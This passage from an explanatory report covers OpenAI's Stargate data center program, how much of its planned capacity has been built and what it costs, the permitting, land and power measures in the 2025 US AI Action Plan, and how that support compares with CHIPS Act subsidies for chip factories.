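# Stargate and the 2025 US AI Action Plan: public support for privately built AI data centers

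## What did the Stargate announcement promise, and what has been built?

Stargate is a program to build data centers in the United States for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. OpenAI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the software and cloud company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX announced it at the White House on January 21, 2025, with a planned investment of $500 billion. Six months later, the Trump administration released an AI Action Plan and an accompanying executive order to speed up permits for such projects, open federal land to them and add electric power. Deliberate government action to expand a chosen industry, or to move it to a chosen place, is called industrial policy. Stargate is an unusual case because the federal government has mostly cleared obstacles while companies and investors find the money.

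The projects are so large because of how developers make frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Training means running huge quantities of text through a model and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions improve. Tens of thousands of specialized chips share the work and constantly exchange results, so developers put them close together. Serving the finished model to users takes still more chips. In 2020 OpenAI researchers popularized "scaling laws", the finding that models improve as developers add data and computing power, or compute. *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, a June 2026 analysis by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy and data center projects, traces OpenAI's demand for giant sites to that work.

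Builders size these sites by electric power. One gigawatt (GW), a billion watts, would supply nearly a million homes (Goldman 2025, *OpenAI plans to build 5 giant U.S. ‘Stargate’ datacenters*). IT power is what the computers draw, while facility power also includes cooling and other uses. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's growth, by default estimates facility power at 1.2 times IT power for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 times for others (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*). Announcements often give a power figure without specifying which kind it is, so a site can appear to grow by 40 percent when the figure has only switched from IT power to facility power. Newer chips also do more computing per watt, so Epoch AI measures a site's computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its peak speed.

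### The announcement of January 2025

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years and to begin deploying $100 billion "immediately". The initial equity investors were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations, and SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, was chairman. The announcement did not say how much each funder would contribute or give the planned capacity in gigawatts.

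The announcement promised "hundreds of thousands" of American jobs. Oracle's statement the same day put the number at 100,000 (Nolan, 2025, *What is the ‘Stargate’ AI project?*). Later figures for individual sites are much smaller. Goldman found 6,400 construction workers at Abilene, Texas, in September 2025, and a county presentation for the New Mexico site forecast 2,500 construction jobs over three years and 800 permanent ones. For the total to reach hundreds of thousands, most of the jobs would have to be outside the data centers.

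President Trump hosted the event, endorsed the project and promised emergency declarations to help it. Nolan also expected executive orders to secure enough energy for the new sites. The federal government put in no money; the first $100 billion was to be private capital, and no US public body appears among the funders. Local governments have been more generous. Goldman describes residents of Abilene and other host communities worrying about billions of dollars in tax abatements.

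OpenAI later credited Trump's leadership and policies with moving the effort along faster than expected. The timing makes that hard to accept fully for Abilene, the only site now running. Land clearing there began in mid-2024. Five months before the White House event, Crusoe, which built the campus, asked Texas for permission to build a gas power plant on the site, and the state approved the request in six days, according to Cleanview.

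Doubts about the money surfaced within months. Particle.news' *Project Stargate Retreats to One Ohio Facility After Data-Center Deals Stall* summarized reports that the venture had not signed a single data center contract since January, that SoftBank's $30 billion funding commitment had become a source of conflict in disagreements over locations and design, and that the near-term plan had shrunk to one modest facility in Ohio. This undated summary from a news aggregator deserves limited weight, but it is consistent with OpenAI later making its largest deal directly with Oracle.

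### From one company to many contracts

Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025. On the day of the Stargate announcement, Microsoft said it was giving up exclusivity for a right of first refusal, which let OpenAI use other providers when Microsoft could not meet its needs. In July 2025, OpenAI and Oracle agreed to develop up to 4.5 GW of data center capacity, in a deal worth more than $300 billion over five years.

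By September, OpenAI (2025) was calling Stargate its "overarching AI infrastructure platform" rather than a company, and its count included projects with CoreWeave, a cloud company that had no part in the January announcement. OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank named five new sites, chosen from more than 300 proposals: Shackelford County and Milam County in Texas, Doña Ana County in New Mexico, Lordstown in Ohio and a Midwestern site later identified as Port Washington, Wisconsin. Together with Abilene and the CoreWeave projects, these sites brought the total to nearly 7 GW of planned capacity and over $400 billion in investment. TechInformed reported that a campus in Saline Township, Michigan, then raised the totals to over 8 GW and $450 billion.

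Stargate is now a label for a set of separate contracts, and at most sites different parties own the building, own the chips and use them. Crusoe built Abilene, Oracle owns the chips inside, and OpenAI is the customer. At Shackelford, Cleanview's *Stargate Frontier* lists Vantage Data Centers as developer and VoltaGrid as power supplier, with OpenAI again buying through Oracle. In Milam County, by contrast, SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy is the landlord, and an OpenAI affiliate has taken a 15-year lease that OpenAI guarantees, according to the trade directory Baxtel. *SB Energy to Build and Operate OpenAI's 1.2GW Stargate Data Center* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that OpenAI and SoftBank also agreed to invest $500 million each in SB Energy.

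Renting from Oracle appeals to OpenAI because it doesn't have to buy everything at the start. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters at Abilene that chips make up a "humongous" share of the cost, while revenue arrives gradually over the months that customers use them. He was talking about a new Nvidia financing arrangement, but the same reasoning applies to renting from Oracle. Somebody still has to pay up front, and at five of the seven sites Oracle has to buy the chips. *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026) reports that Oracle raised another $20 billion in November 2026. Oracle then said that it had all the funding it needed for the OpenAI contract, and that any media reports to the contrary would be wrong.

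OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but dropped the idea in March 2026, and Microsoft took up the adjacent 900 MW with Crusoe. In August, the small trade site Compute Forecast reported that OpenAI no longer relied mainly on Stargate and was getting more of its capacity from Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and Oracle (*OpenAI's Chris Malone Departs as Data Center Strategy Shifts*). It also reported that OpenAI's projected compute spending through 2030 fell from about $1.4 trillion to $600 billion in February, then rose to $750 billion. Also in August, OpenAI leased a planned 10 GW campus in Ohio from SB Energy (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). OpenAI was already renting at the Stargate sites, so the change is probably in its mix of landlords, and calling it a shift "from Stargate to leasing" is a bit misleading.

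### Ten gigawatts secured, less than one running

In April 2026 OpenAI announced that it had passed its goal, which *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as securing 10 GW of capacity in the United States by 2029. The document dates that commitment to January 2025, but the announcement that month set a target only in dollars. The gigawatt target came later and is easier to meet, because secured capacity means capacity that a company has contracted or planned, even if no one has built it.

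OpenAI also said in September 2025 that it was on a clear path to securing the full 10 GW by the end of that year. It probably missed that date. It added more than 3 GW in the 90 days before the April post, so the total was below 10 GW at the end of January unless it had passed 13 GW by the time of the post.

The capacity now operating is harder to establish from outside. The most careful public estimates come from Epoch AI, whose *Methodology* combines satellite images, permits and company statements. Analysts count the cooling units around a building, and the fans on each unit, to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove and hence how much power the computers can draw. When they know the number and type of chips, they multiply the number by the server power needed per chip, which is more reliable. They estimate that their figures for IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true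 value about 80 percent of the time. The estimate for Abilene should be more accurate, because six sources put each building's facility power between 139 and 190 MW. Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey of all seven sites published on April 17, put Abilene's running capacity at 0.6 GW of facility power. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, and Epoch AI halved its figure to 0.3 GW. Only two of the four buildings that had looked finished from above were running.

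Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts each building at 103 MW of IT power. It reports that Building 1 was running by late September 2025, Building 2 by late December, and Buildings 3 and 4 around May 23, 2026. On September 10, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 618 MW, which is the confirmed total. Epoch AI dates the last two to November 1, for a total of 824 MW and about a million H100-equivalents, but that date assumes that Building 8 would take as long as Building 3 had. Oracle described the campus as "nearly complete" in late November, which suggests that the November 1 date is slightly early.

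OpenAI trained its frontier model GPT-5.5 at the Abilene campus and announced this in April 2026, when two buildings there were operational. Oracle has since said that a later model, Astra-6, was also trained there.

None of the other six sites had any computing capacity running when Epoch AI last updated its figures. Shackelford may be the next to start operating. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* gives a July estimate of August 2027 for the first building, based on the completion date in a state filing plus six months for fitting out. Oracle is well ahead of that estimate. It said in November that the site had all its permits and that racks of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips would arrive in the coming weeks. In New Mexico, satellite images from June show structural work but no finished roofs, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. Two buildings in Port Washington were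 about half roofed in July (Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin*). The latest image in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Michigan*, from March, shows groundwork for one building.

The gap between promise and progress is widest at the two SoftBank sites. In September 2025 OpenAI said that Milam County and Lordstown could together reach 1.5 GW within 18 months, or by spring 2027. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* projects that the Texas site will not be complete until the end of 2028. That date is deliberately cautious, but an estimate based on Epoch AI's data on how long other sites took would still be about January 2028.

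The plan for a data center in Lordstown has been in doubt from the start. A participant in talks with the project's representatives told the local paper that the building would be a "showroom", too small to be of any practical use. In The Vindicator's *Lordstown chosen as one of five AI data center sites* (2025), an OpenAI spokeswoman replied that every location would be an AI data center. Baxtel now expects the plant to make data center equipment, now that the city has banned new data center proposals. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Lordstown* still lists a 214 MW data center there, with a roof mostly in place by July 2026. That figure is based on subtracting Milam County's 1.2 GW from the promised 1.5 GW, so it assumes the promised total will be built.

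The table combines the facility power in Epoch AI's April survey with the newer figures from its pages on each site.

| Site | Builder; chip owner | Planned facility power (GW) | Planned IT power (MW) | Running IT power (MW) | Expected completion | Status as of (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe; Oracle | 1.2 | 824 | 824 (618 confirmed) | November 2026 | November 1 |
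| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage; Oracle | 2.0 | 1,400 | 0 | November 2028 | July 8 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK; Oracle | 2.2 | 1,750 | 0 | December 2028 | July 31 |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy; SoftBank | 1.2 | 857 | 0 | December 2028 | July 8 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage; Oracle | 1.3 | 902 | 0 | December 2028 | July 24 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital; Oracle | 1.4 | 988 | 0 | December 2028 | May 22 |
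| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn; SoftBank | under 0.3 | 214 | 0 | March 2027 | August 25 |

Abilene's 824 MW of IT power is 12 percent of the roughly 6.9 GW planned. Abilene is about an eighth of OpenAI's 10 GW if that figure means facility power, and a twelfth if it means IT power. The share already running could be higher, because OpenAI's count has also included CoreWeave projects, some of which may be running.

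### What $500 billion buys

Epoch AI estimates that Abilene's 824 MW cost $31.2 billion, or about $38 billion per GW of IT power. At that price, $500 billion would buy about 13 GW.

Dividing Abilene's estimated cost by its power just returns Epoch AI's assumption of $38 billion per GW, which it applies to every site instead of working from Abilene's bills. The $38 billion consists of $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for the building, land and utility works. It covers costs only until a site starts up, so it excludes electricity, staff, repairs, interest and replacement chips.

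A private power plant probably adds to the cost as well. According to Cleanview, Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, told Stanford students that its data centers cost $19.2 billion per GW, including the gas plants. Cleanview used the figure in a comparison of building costs that excluded chips. If he meant GW of IT power, replacing Epoch AI's $12 billion with his figure raises the total to about $45 billion per GW, and $500 billion then buys 11 GW.

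OpenAI's own figures give a higher cost per gigawatt. Ten gigawatts for $500 billion is $50 billion per GW, and the later tally of 8 GW for $450 billion is about $56 billion per GW. Epoch AI's estimates for all seven sites total only $263 billion. Some of the gap may be rent and running costs, since OpenAI describes the Oracle deal as a sum over five years, but its announcements don't break the totals down. The finished part of Abilene accounts for at most a third of the $100 billion promised "immediately". The rest could be in half-built sites and chip orders, which Epoch AI doesn't count until a building is running.

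### Jet engines against the grid

At the White House, Trump said the companies would generate their own electricity at the data centers, and much of Stargate does work this way. According to Cleanview, its developers are building 6.8 GW of on-site power, mostly to avoid the wait for a grid connection, which in Northern Virginia had grown from two years to as much as seven. The usual large gas turbines had waiting lists just as long, so Crusoe bought 29 smaller ones derived from aircraft engines. Vantage ordered more than 670 piston engines for the Shackelford site.

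Cleanview argues that the bet has gone badly so far. Crusoe had the first two Abilene buildings running 12 months after vertical construction began, faster than any other project Cleanview has measured. But problems with power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days at a time in its first winter, and the third and fourth buildings missed their March 2026 date. The project was also expensive, at Lochmiller's figure of $19.2 billion per GW, compared with $9 to 11 billion for a typical data center building without chips. Amazon's grid-powered site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which it is building for OpenAI's rival Anthropic, passed 1 GW in March 2026, which Cleanview put at five times what Stargate had.

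This comparison correctly puts New Carlisle ahead of Abilene, but the ratio is too high. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* gives the Indiana site 910 MW of IT power that March, so Cleanview's gigawatt must be facility power, while its figure of about 200 MW for Abilene is IT power. On IT power alone, New Carlisle's lead was about 4.4 to 1. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle passed 1 GW of IT power in October, and Abilene's planned size is below that level. The sites are closer in computing capacity, because the Nvidia chips at Abilene do more computing per watt than Amazon's own chips. Epoch AI credits Abilene with 1,019,000 H100-equivalents in November and New Carlisle with 818,000. Abilene's lead depends on its last two buildings, without which it has 764,000.

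It is unclear whether gas power caused the delays. Epoch AI's March 2026 images show the Abilene power plant apparently complete while Buildings 3 and 4 were still not fully operational, which suggests that fitting out the buildings was the bottleneck, at least for those two. Amazon also started clearing land about four months earlier, and its buildings don't use the external cooling equipment that Abilene needs. In its April survey, Epoch AI had expected on-site gas to save Stargate time but cost it more money. The extra cost is well supported, but comparing two sites can't establish whether gas saved time. A fair test would require an estimate of how long Abilene would have waited for the grid.

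Generating power on site also brings permit problems. In March 2026 New Mexico's Land Office blocked a pipeline that would carry gas to the Doña Ana County campus, where the developers plan 2.45 GW of fuel cells, and environmental groups have asked federal regulators to allow more time for public comment. Cleanview thinks that could delay the project by years.

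## What did the July 2025 Action Plan change for data centers, permits and power?

On July 23, 2025, six months after the Stargate announcement, the White House released *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The law firm Skadden (2025) counted over 90 federal actions in it, under three pillars covering innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Another firm, Latham & Watkins, noted that the Plan is not formally binding on agencies or companies.

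President Trump signed three executive orders to accompany the Action Plan, and the one on data centers is *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. An executive order binds federal agencies within existing law, but it cannot amend a statute or overrule a state permit. This one, by its own terms, creates no rights enforceable in court.

The Plan's infrastructure pillar, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), starts from the claim that US permitting makes it "almost impossible" to build at the necessary speed. Crusoe built the first part of Abilene quickly, which is a counterexample to that claim.

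### Which projects qualify

The order's benefits go to any "Qualifying Project". It first defines a data center project as a facility that needs more than 100 MW of new load for AI training, inference (running a finished model), simulation or synthetic data. Such a project can then qualify in any of four ways:

- Its sponsor commits at least $500 million in capital spending.
- It adds more than 100 MW of electric load.
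- It protects national security.
- The secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it.

The list is almost redundant for data centers, because any facility that meets the definition already adds more than 100 MW. A single building at Abilene would qualify. The other routes matter more for suppliers, since the order also covers power lines, gas pipelines, turbines, chips and network switches, along with the factories that make them. Its list of power sources includes gas, coal, nuclear, geothermal and other "dispatchable baseload" plants, which operators can run on demand, but does not mention wind or solar.

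The order also tells the secretary of commerce to launch an initiative to support these projects financially. This support could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements (contracts to buy what a project produces). The order provides no new money, because only Congress can do that.

A related clause limits environmental review. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) applies to "major Federal actions", and federal money can turn a private project into one. Under the order, financial help does not make a project a major federal action if the agency lacks substantial control over how the recipient uses it. Agencies are to presume they lack that control when the help covers less than 50 percent of a project's cost. Epoch AI estimates Abilene's cost at $31.2 billion, so a similar campus could receive almost $15.6 billion in federal support without the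 money triggering a review. A federal permit or lease could still trigger one, and a court might not accept the presumption.

### Shorter reviews under NEPA

NEPA requires a federal agency to study the environmental effects of a decision before making it, but it does not forbid harmful projects. Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026) describes three levels of review. The fullest is an environmental impact statement, which is for actions with a foreseeable significant effect. An environmental assessment is for actions whose effects are probably not significant, or are unknown. The lightest is a categorical exclusion, which covers a class of actions that an agency has found normally have no significant effect. According to Bloomberg Law's *White House Gives Agencies Playbook on Permitting Shortcuts* (2026), an exclusion can cut the timeline from several years to a few weeks in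 the most extreme cases.

The Plan called for new exclusions for data centers, and the order told agencies to create them on any sufficient basis. Under guidance from the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ, 2026), an agency writes a record showing that the class of actions is normally harmless, consults the council for about 30 days, and then publishes a notice. It doesn't have to ask for public comment, and it can skip most of this work by adopting another agency's exclusion.

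In February 2026 the Energy Department created a categorical exclusion for building and operating advanced nuclear reactors (Department of Energy, *Notice of New Categorical Exclusion for Advanced Nuclear Reactors (February 2026)*, 2026). In June it adopted two of the Agriculture Department's exclusions (Department of Energy, *DOE Adoption of Department of Agriculture CXs (June 16, 2026)*, 2026). The reactor exclusion may eventually help power AI campuses, but probably not those due to open in 2028.

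Adding more categorical exclusions may help less than it seems. Clean Air Task Force found that 91 percent of energy-related federal actions already go through as exclusions. Minor repairs and power plants count equally in that figure, and larger solar projects were more likely to get a fuller review. A gigawatt campus would save the most time from an exclusion, but an agency would also find it hardest to show that the effects of that kind of project are normally insignificant.

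Cutting a review short can also delay a project. Interior Department officials approved what was then the first data center on federal land, in Nevada, by relying on a review they had completed for a solar plant. The department's appeals board put the approval on hold, finding that environmental groups were likely to prove a NEPA violation, according to Law360's *Interior Board Stays BLM Data Center Approval In Nevada*.

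FAST-41, a program named after part of a 2015 transportation law, coordinates federal reviews without waiving any of them. Under the order, an agency first identifies a project to the federal permitting council. The council's director can then list it as a "transparency project" and publish its schedule on a public dashboard. After that, it can become a "covered project", for which the agencies agree on a joint timetable and have to explain delays. Covered status is ordinarily for projects that need a NEPA review and don't qualify for a shortened one, so a project with an exclusion will usually have little use for FAST-41. The order therefore asks the council to look for other ways to admit projects that don't meet the criteria. An Ohio project, PORTS-Pike, became the first in the program's high-performance computing sector.

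### Water and air permits

Under section 404 of the Clean Water Act, a developer needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers to fill in federally protected streams or wetlands. "Nationwide" permits approve common types of work in advance. The Plan suggested exploring a nationwide permit for data centers. It would cover sites large enough for a modern AI data center, and developers would not have to notify the Corps before building.

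The Army Corps of Engineers has so far only partly followed the plan. Its 2026 rule added data centers by name to an existing permit for commercial developments but kept the half-acre limit on lost wetlands and the advance notice requirement (the law firm Sidley's *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Finalizes 2026 Nationwide Permit Reissuance and Modifications*). The environmental group NRDC still objects that the rule "opens a new shortcut for data centers" and says the Corps has also announced a separate permit pathway (NRDC's *Army Corps Reissues Fast‑Track Permits That Endanger Streams and Wetlands*).

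A 2023 Supreme Court ruling probably mattered more than either. It sharply reduced the number of streams and wetlands that the Clean Water Act protects. *The 'time-consuming' permits dozens of data centers are skipping* (Willson, 2026) reports on an analysis of 95 Army Corps documents and permit records, which found at least 26 data centers being built in sensitive streams and wetlands with streamlined permits, and dozens more with no wetlands permit. One of these was Stargate's 600-acre site in Milam County, Texas. In 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told regulators to read the ruling even more narrowly, and the site's developers then withdrew their permit request. This is the clearest case of federal policy removing a step for a Stargate project. But Epoch AI doesn't expect the site to be complete until late 2028, so the wetlands permit was probably not the main cause of delay.

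Air permits matter more for Stargate because its developers rely heavily on their own gas plants. Only some of EPA's changes are final. In July 2026, EPA (2026) issued guidance that its Acid Rain Program, which limits sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, does not apply to power plants with no connection to a public grid. Two other changes were still proposals in September, when Harder (2026) reviewed them in *Trump moves to ease environmental rules for data centers*. The first would let developers do more construction before they have an air permit. The second would drop the federal minimum for public participation in permits for smaller pollution sources and leave that choice to state and local regulators.

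EPA may also start treating some temporary gas turbines as mobile equipment, which would make them easier to permit. In January 2026 it wrote an exemption that would take effect if it adopts separate standards for portable turbines. John Walke of NRDC told Harder that senior EPA officials had described a hasty upcoming proposal driven by data centers. Elon Musk's xAI is already in court over whether temporary turbines near the Tennessee-Mississippi border are exempt from the rules for stationary plants.

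The proposal on smaller sources is important because developers have an incentive to keep their permitted emissions below the threshold for a major source. One Texas permit for VoltaGrid caps nitrogen oxides at 49.97 tons a year, 60 pounds below the local threshold. Environmental groups have threatened to sue, alleging that companies divide or limit projects to avoid tougher controls and public review. Their notice names two companies, VoltaGrid and Vantage, which are also the power supplier and developer at Stargate's Shackelford site, though the permit may be for another of their projects.

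The administration's measures are mostly still proposals, and the federal air and water statutes remain in place, so Michael Gerrard, a climate law specialist at Columbia University, overstated the change when he called its approach "a wholesale bypass of environmental law". EPA says it is speeding up permits without weakening protection, and the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, argues that fast construction and strong safeguards are compatible. Neither reply addresses the loss of public notice, which is harder to dismiss as red tape. Near Canton, Ohio, residents learned of an Amazon-backed data center only after construction equipment had arrived. The Corps had already issued the only federal permit the project needed, with no chance for public comment.

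### Federal land, with and without conditions

The Plan asked agencies with large landholdings to find sites for data centers and their power plants. President Biden had already started down this road. On January 14, 2025, a week before the Stargate announcement, he signed order 14141, which the Federal Register printed as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). It told the Defense and Energy departments to look for at least three sites each, choose developers by June 30, 2025, and aim for full operation by the end of 2027. The leases would have carried conditions. Developers had to:

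- obtain enough new clean power to match the data center's use hour by hour, from sources such as solar, nuclear, or gas plants that capture at least 90 percent of their carbon dioxide;
- pay all the costs, including environmental reviews, new transmission lines and fair market rent;
- follow security standards for the site and for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- agree to work with the government's AI Safety Institute on evaluating models for national security and other significant risks;
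- use an appropriate share of advanced chips made in the United States as far as practicable, or help to qualify US-made chips for use.

The selection process also gave weight to labor standards and protecting other customers from higher electricity bills. Trump's July order revoked all of this and set no comparable conditions. The change did not affect Stargate's seven original sites, because none of them is in the federal land program.

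The program continued after the policy changed. The Energy Department listed 16 possible sites in April 2025, while Biden's order was still in force. The day after the Plan came out, the department chose Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina (Department of Energy, *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025)). By October it had asked for proposals at every site except Paducah (Nuclear News, *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025)), and it asked for proposals there in November.

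Paducah, a former uranium enrichment plant in western Kentucky, is the most advanced of the four. In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop a 1.8 GW campus there and the utility NextEra to build its power supply. The department puts the private investment at more than $100 billion and expects construction to finish in 2031 (*Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026)). It says the campus would take up about 785 acres of leased land. Cleanup of the old plant will continue around the campus until about 2065 and cost about $17 billion (ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026)).

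At Savannah River, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026) picked the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a 1 GW data center, but stressed that this was not a final award. At Oak Ridge, the department turned down, at least for now, the proposals it had asked for and shifted its attention to Paducah and a second former enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. As of late August, it still had to complete and sign the leases for both sites (Pounds, *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*).

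Portsmouth appears to be the 10 GW campus that OpenAI leased from SB Energy the same month. If so, federal land matters much more to OpenAI's next round of building than it did to the first. Dropping Biden's conditions also matters more on federal land than it did in Texas. For instance, Paducah's planned 2 GW of gas power would have failed the clean-power test without carbon capture.

### The grid, and the rest of the pillar

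The Plan recommends three steps on electricity. The first is to stabilize the grid by keeping existing power plants from closing too early and using backup generators during peak demand. The second is to get more from existing lines through upgrades and better management, and to have large customers cut their use when the grid is short of power. The third is to connect new "dispatchable" plants quickly and support advanced geothermal, nuclear fission and fusion. This part of the Plan sets no targets in gigawatts and doesn't assign the work to any agency.

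The first step was already under way. Since May 2025 the Energy Department had been using emergency orders to keep some plants open past their retirement dates, beginning with the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan. Connecting new customers is harder for the federal government to control, because states regulate retail electricity and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent agency, oversees interstate transmission. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to write federal rules for connecting loads above 20 MW directly to the transmission system. Such rules could shorten the wait that pushed Stargate's builders toward their own gas plants, but Wright could only ask for them. A year later, *How DOE Is Tackling the Data Center Power Crunch* (Lyons-Burt, 2026) still described the department as "pushing grid reforms".

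The pillar's smaller recommendations include new technical standards for military and intelligence data centers, which should be able to withstand attacks by the most capable states. The Plan also calls for keeping foreign adversaries' technology out of AI infrastructure and the power and telecommunications networks behind it, and for building the domestic computing stack on American products. It doesn't specify whether a chip designed in California and made in Taiwan counts as American. Biden's order had settled this for federal sites by calling for chips made in the United States. The Plan also proposes a national list of priority jobs in the building trades, such as electricians and cooling technicians, with voluntary skill standards and more apprenticeships.

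### What the federal government doesn't control

Most large data centers are on private land, where state air permits, utilities and local zoning usually matter more than NEPA. States can speed up or delay these projects. Texas approved Crusoe's gas plant in under a week in 2024 but paused permits for part of 2026. The pause ended in November, allowing a 2.6 GW on-site gas plant for OpenAI to go ahead, according to Cleanview. In New Mexico, the State Land Office blocked the gas pipeline to the Doña Ana County campus.

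Local governments can stop a project altogether. Lordstown has banned new data center proposals. Pounds reports that the two Tennessee counties around Oak Ridge have adopted two-year moratoriums, though these don't apply inside the city. Even at the Paducah site, which is on federal land, the agreement to supply electricity needs approval from Kentucky's Public Service Commission.

Public opinion gives local officials a reason to use these powers. In a May 2026 Gallup poll that Harder cites, roughly 70 percent of Americans opposed data centers in their area, most often because of environmental and resource concerns. Some of them may accept data centers elsewhere, but any site could face opposition from the people who live near it. PBS News' *EPA proposal could leave the public in the dark on data* (2026) described the backlash as having transformed the midterm campaign. After the Democrats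 won in November, Reuters reported that investors were worried about slower data center construction. The Democrats' victory is only weak evidence that people were voting against data centers, because opposition to them comes from both parties.

The objection the administration has tried hardest to answer is that data centers raise other customers' electricity bills. Utilities normally recover the cost of new plants and lines from their customers. If a data center doesn't cover the full cost of what a utility builds for it, or leaves before paying it off, households and other businesses make up the difference. Under the administration's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, AI projects are supposed to meet their own power needs without shifting costs to other customers. OpenAI made similar commitments on November 5, 2026.

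Paying for a dedicated power plant covers the most direct cost, but a large new gas user can still push up fuel prices for everyone else, and the data center may need the grid if its plant fails. The Energy Department says that Paducah's generation and storage would exceed the campus's needs and leave electricity for the region. The margin looks thin, because the plan has 2 GW of gas generation for a 1.8 GW campus, which leaves 0.2 GW to spare when everything is running. The 2.6 GW of batteries can store electricity for later but can't generate any. If the 1.8 GW is only IT power, the campus would need at least 2.1 GW in total by Epoch AI's usual ratios, leaving no surplus at full load.

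## How does support for data centers differ from industrial policy for chips?

When OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, the federal government already had a large program of grants and tax credits for chip factories. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $52.7 billion, including $39 billion for grants to manufacturers. It also created a tax credit worth 25 percent of a company's investment in a chip factory. In 2025 Congress raised the credit to 35 percent for property that enters service in 2026 or later. The credit has no overall cap, so it may cost more than the grants.

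Congress subsidized chip factories to get companies to build in the United States, which they would otherwise have avoided. In 2022 nearly all of the most advanced chips came from Taiwan and South Korea, where a factory costs less to build and run. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, won $6.6 billion toward Arizona factories on which it planned to spend more than $65 billion. Data center developers mostly want to build in the United States anyway. They are short of power and time, so a cash grant would make less difference to them.

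The chip money came with conditions. For ten years, recipients could not expand their advanced chip production in China by more than 5 percent. Companies with large awards also had to share unexpectedly high profits with the government and could not spend the grants on share buybacks. The Commerce Department paid in installments as each factory reached agreed milestones.

In August 2025 the Trump administration converted Intel's grants into a stake of about 10 percent in the company, for $8.9 billion. Of that, $5.7 billion was CHIPS Act money that Intel had been awarded but not yet received, and $3.2 billion came from a program for secure military chips. Intel had already received $2.2 billion, so the public total was $11.1 billion. The deal kept the limits on buybacks and on expansion in certain countries, but dropped the profit-sharing and the construction milestones. Taxpayers now gain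 if Intel's shares rise, but the government has less power to make Intel build the factories.

| Form of support | Chip factories | Data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | $39 billion for manufacturing grants | No dedicated grant program |
| Tax relief | Credit of 25 percent, later 35 percent | General write-off for equipment; state and local tax breaks |
| Land | Mostly private sites | Energy Department sites for lease |
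| Permits | Exemption from NEPA review for many projects (2024) | New NEPA exclusions, FAST-41, looser wetlands rules |
| Power | Mostly left to states and utilities | Orders keeping old plants open; new plants on or near federal sites |
| Foreign capital | TSMC and Samsung invest alongside US grants | SoftBank and MGX equity; Japanese public lending for power |
| Credit guarantees | Up to $75 billion in federal loans and guarantees authorized | Private guarantees; some federal loans for power suppliers |
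| Conditions | Limits on China expansion and buybacks; profit-sharing | Pledges to cover power costs; few security terms |
| Who owns the result | Companies, with a public stake in Intel | Companies and investors; possible public stake in an Ohio gas plant |

Public help for data centers has come mainly through land, permits, power and diplomacy. Federal money has played a smaller part. The 2025 tax law lets any business deduct the full cost of servers in the year it starts using them, and the Energy Department lent Constellation Energy $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island whose output Microsoft has agreed to buy.

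### PORTS-Pike

PORTS-Pike, the Ohio campus that OpenAI leased in August 2026, receives most of these forms of help. The Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, near Piketon in Pike County, enriched uranium until 2001. It was on the Energy Department's 2025 list of possible data center sites, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*.

The government announced the power plant first, as part of a trade deal with Japan. In July 2025, the United States agreed to cap its tariff on most Japanese imports at 15 percent, and Japan pledged up to $550 billion for American projects. Power Magazine's *SB Energy Tapped for Proposed 9.2‑GW Ohio Gas Power Plant* describes how projects are chosen and funded. A committee under the commerce secretary recommends projects, and the president picks them. Japan then has at least 45 business days to decide whether to pay, typically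 through loans that its public finance agencies make or back. If it declines, the United States can raise tariffs. The first three projects, announced in February 2026, included a 9.2 GW gas plant near Portsmouth, Ohio, costing about $33 billion. PJM, the regional grid operator, had not known about the plant.

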